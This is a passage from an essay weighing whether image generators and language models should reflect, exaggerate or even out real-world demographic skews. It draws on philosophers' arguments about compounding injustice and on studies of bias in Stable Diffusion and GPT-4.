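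Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains why better data wouldn't help. *Past injustice and future harm*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her 2020 talk, gives a parole algorithm as an example of what she calls an accuracy-affecting injustice. The algorithm was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk, and more accurate predictions would reduce that unfairness. But Hellman (2023) points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that past injustice also creates real differences in people's skills, health and wealth. A lender may correctly predict that a woman will struggle to repay a loan because discrimination kept her parents from building savings. Refusing her the loan compounds the original injustice, and more accurate data would only support the refusal.

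Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting crime. If the past differs by race, any prediction based on it will too, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it. She therefore considers adjustments to the algorithm superficial at best. She would rather change how courts respond to predictions, for example by offering support to people at high risk instead of restraining them.

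These arguments all concern decisions that affect real people. Applying them to pictures takes a further step, because drawing an imaginary engineer doesn't deprive anyone of a job. In a 2020 draft of her paper, Hellman lists several duties that past injustice might create: to work for fairer institutions, to compensate its victims, or to observe limits in dealing with them. A duty not to compound injustice seems to be a limit of this sort, but drawing a man who doesn't exist doesn't involve dealing with a victim.

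A critic of accurate pictures could instead appeal to the duty to work for fairer institutions, but that duty leaves people much more freedom in how they fulfil it. Or the critic could argue that the pictures themselves keep the skew going. The experiments with image search give this some support, though they found only small effects on viewers' beliefs.

### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

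Another argument against reflection doesn't depend on long-term effects. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), considers someone who infers from a customer's race that the customer will tip badly. In an unequal society, the evidence might support this belief, and it might even be true. Basu argues that the belief can still wrong the customer, because moral standards apply to beliefs as well as actions.

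A visitor to an engineering firm meets a woman and assumes she is an assistant. If most women in the building are assistants, the guess is sensible, but a woman who is an engineer and has heard it for ten years still has reason to resent it. A common reply is that the visitor wrongs her only if he acts on the guess, for example by asking her for coffee. The distinction between guessing and acting matters less for a model, because its output is already something done to or for a user.

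GPT-4 made a comparable guess in the study by Zack and colleagues, when given the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat. It ranked the correct diagnosis, infectious mononucleosis, first for every White patient but for only 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the other 18 in each group, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. The researchers call such results troubling even if the associations partly reflect real prevalence. They found no sign that GPT-4 was using prevalence sensibly, since it didn't consistently do better for groups in which the correct disease was more common.

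Lawrence Blum's *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004) gives this argument limited support, because it defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations. But some of the faults Blum describes, such as failing to see people as individuals or to notice the variety within a group, don't depend on the size of the error. These faults apply especially well to modal output. A model that depicts every housekeeper as Hispanic leaves out the ethnic variety among housekeepers, and would do so even if 95 per cent of them were Hispanic.

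Both philosophers write about how we see actual people, so their arguments apply more directly to a captioning program that calls a woman at a laptop a man than to an image generator that invents someone. The woman in the photograph has grounds for complaint whether or not the program exaggerates the number of men with laptops.

### If not the statistics, then what?

A developer who rejects 16 per cent needs another figure. It could be half, the share of women among engineering graduates, or the unknown share there would be if nobody had ever discriminated against women. Each choice relies on a disputed view about which differences are unjust. Wachter and colleagues accept that bias-transforming measures require an explicit decision of this kind, and warn that it can interact with existing biases in ways that aren't obvious.

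Critics of reflection reply that using the existing distribution is also a decision, and that it looks neutral only because nobody had to make it openly. Both sides therefore have to defend a choice, but this doesn't settle which figure a developer should use.

Another reply is that we can know a figure should be higher without knowing how much higher. If discrimination has kept women out of engineering, 16 per cent is too low, whatever the figure would be in a just society, and 30 per cent would be an improvement. This argument justifies a change but doesn't set an exact target, so developers who accept it could still disagree about whether to stop at 30 or go on to 50.

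Labour statistics are a harder problem for the view that reflection is always wrong. The BLS tables reflect inequality as accurately as anyone can manage, yet nobody thinks the BLS wrongs women by publishing them, and people who want to change the workforce rely on them.

A critic of reflection can answer that a table presents the skew as a fact about the workforce, which readers can question, while a generator simply presents a man as what an engineer looks like. Van der Linden and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write that matching the BLS figures "can naturalize inequities", or make them seem natural. If this is right, the fault is in reproducing a skew without disclosing it, and a note with the real figures might partly correct that.

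Concealing a skew can be just as misleading as exaggerating it. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that output more balanced than reality may offer only "surface fairness" that hides deeper disparities. If a firm whose staff is 16 per cent women illustrates its recruitment page with equal numbers of male and female engineers, it deceives the women who apply.

### Erasure, insult and effects

The arguments so far rest on how a model's percentages compare with a target, either the workforce or a fairer distribution. But a percentage might matter only as a sign of something else, such as whether a group is visible at all.

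Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it is open to them, and that role models who contradict a stereotype can increase motivation. On this basis, distance from the labour statistics is the wrong measure. Women are 3.5 per cent of electricians in the BLS figures and about 3.5 per cent of the engineers generated by Stable Diffusion. A generator that exactly matched the statistics for electricians would give viewers as few women to identify with as one that grossly exaggerates the skew among engineers. In either case, someone who generated ten pictures would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing no women.

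Percentages also don't measure how a model portrays people. A generator could get women's share of construction workers right and still draw all the women as the sexualized caricatures that Kay and colleagues found in Google's results.

Zack and colleagues tested for a similar problem by changing only the patient's race and gender in scenarios designed to detect bias in nurses. GPT-4 rated its agreement with statements about the patient from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that the patient was abusing the painkiller Percocet, its average rating was 2.8 for Black men but between 2.2 and 2.4 for women of every group. The bias didn't always run against the same group, since ratings for the statement that the patient was exaggerating their pain were highest for White men. Ratings differed significantly by race or gender for five of the 22 statements. A hospital's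 model could invent Black patients in exactly the right proportion and still give such answers about real ones.

If portrayal and effects are what matter, a model can be harmful even when it matches every statistic. It can also reverse the statistics without doing harm. Making 84 per cent of engineers women and 87 per cent of nurses men in a children's story might do some good and would probably hurt nobody. But in a set of medical cases, reversing which groups most often have a disease could delay someone's diagnosis.

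The main difficulty with this position is practical. Counting the women in 1,000 pictures takes little work, while an experiment to detect a small effect on people's beliefs may need thousands of participants. Developers who ignored percentages until they had proof of harm would be ignoring the only warning they are likely to get in time. The position also depends on facts about the world. An accurate set of pictures of popes contains no women, and this isn't erasure, because no pope has been a woman. To know that a model has erased Black workers from a profession, as GPT-4 nearly did in many jobs, one has to know that Black people work in it.

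### Three models compared

A generator could match the labour statistics, so that women are 16 per cent of its engineers and 87 per cent of its nurses. A second could exaggerate the skew by squaring the odds, which gives 3.5 and 98 per cent. A third could produce equal numbers of women and men in every job.

| What makes an output wrong | Matching model | Exaggerating model | Even-split model |
|---|---|---|---|
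| Misrepresenting the facts | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong, by a larger margin |
| Passing on past injustice | Wrong | Worse | Better, if half is the right target |
| Erasure, insult or harmful effects | Depends on portrayal and use | Usually worse, as minorities nearly vanish | Visible minorities, but harmful where proportions matter |

Anyone who objects only to inaccuracy would have to object more to an even split than to exaggeration. The exaggerating model is off by 12.5 percentage points for engineers and 11 for nurses, while the even-split model is off by 34 and 37. Yet many people who condemn exaggerated stereotypes would not object to a generator that showed as many women as men.

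People who object to exaggeration but not to reflection could defend an even split as an open policy that misleads nobody once the developer has announced it. But a developer could also announce that its generator draws only male engineers, and that would hardly make the policy acceptable. A more convincing reason to treat exaggeration differently from an even split is that exaggeration makes a group scarcer where it is already scarce. Seshadri and colleagues give this sort of reason when they object that amplification reinforces stereotypes and widens disparities. An accurate skew might reinforce stereotypes too, so anyone who relies on this reason has accepted part of the case against reflection.

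The even split is also a problem for those who object to passing on injustice, because it adds 34 women to every 100 pictured engineers but removes 37 from every 100 pictured nurses. If the aim is to make up for women's exclusion from well-paid professions, it isn't obvious why men should gain so many places in pictures of a job that women mostly do. If the aim is to loosen the link between gender and work in general, more male nurses are as welcome as more female engineers. The objection to passing on injustice is compatible with either aim, so it doesn't settle how many pictured nurses should be men.

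Judging by effects leads to different choices for different uses. An even split suits a careers leaflet for schoolchildren, who need to know that both jobs are open to them. A hospital that generates typical nurses to plan its stock of uniforms needs the real proportions. For historical subjects, an imposed mixture can be offensive as well as inaccurate. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. The developer of a general-purpose generator doesn't know which of these uses a user has in mind when they ask for "a photo of a nurse".

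### How much worse is exaggeration than reflection?

Whether an output is wrong and how much harm it does are separate questions. A false claim that nobody believes can be wrong without doing harm. Accurate statistics may discourage a girl from becoming an engineer, but it isn't wrong to publish them. So exaggeration may be the greater wrong even if accurate pictures cause most of the harm.

How small a part exaggeration plays depends on the harm. In a rough calculation from Kay and colleagues' regression, the real skew accounted for about three-quarters of the effect on viewers' beliefs, and exaggeration accounted for the rest.

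Exaggeration reduces women's visibility more than reflection does. Someone who generates ten pictures of engineers has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing no women if the model draws men and women equally often. The chance is 17 per cent if the model matches the workforce and 70 per cent if women are 3.5 per cent of the engineers it draws. Exaggeration accounts for about three-quarters of the increase from 0.1 to 70 per cent. Correcting it would do little to change what people believe about who becomes an engineer, but most people who generated ten pictures would see at least one woman.
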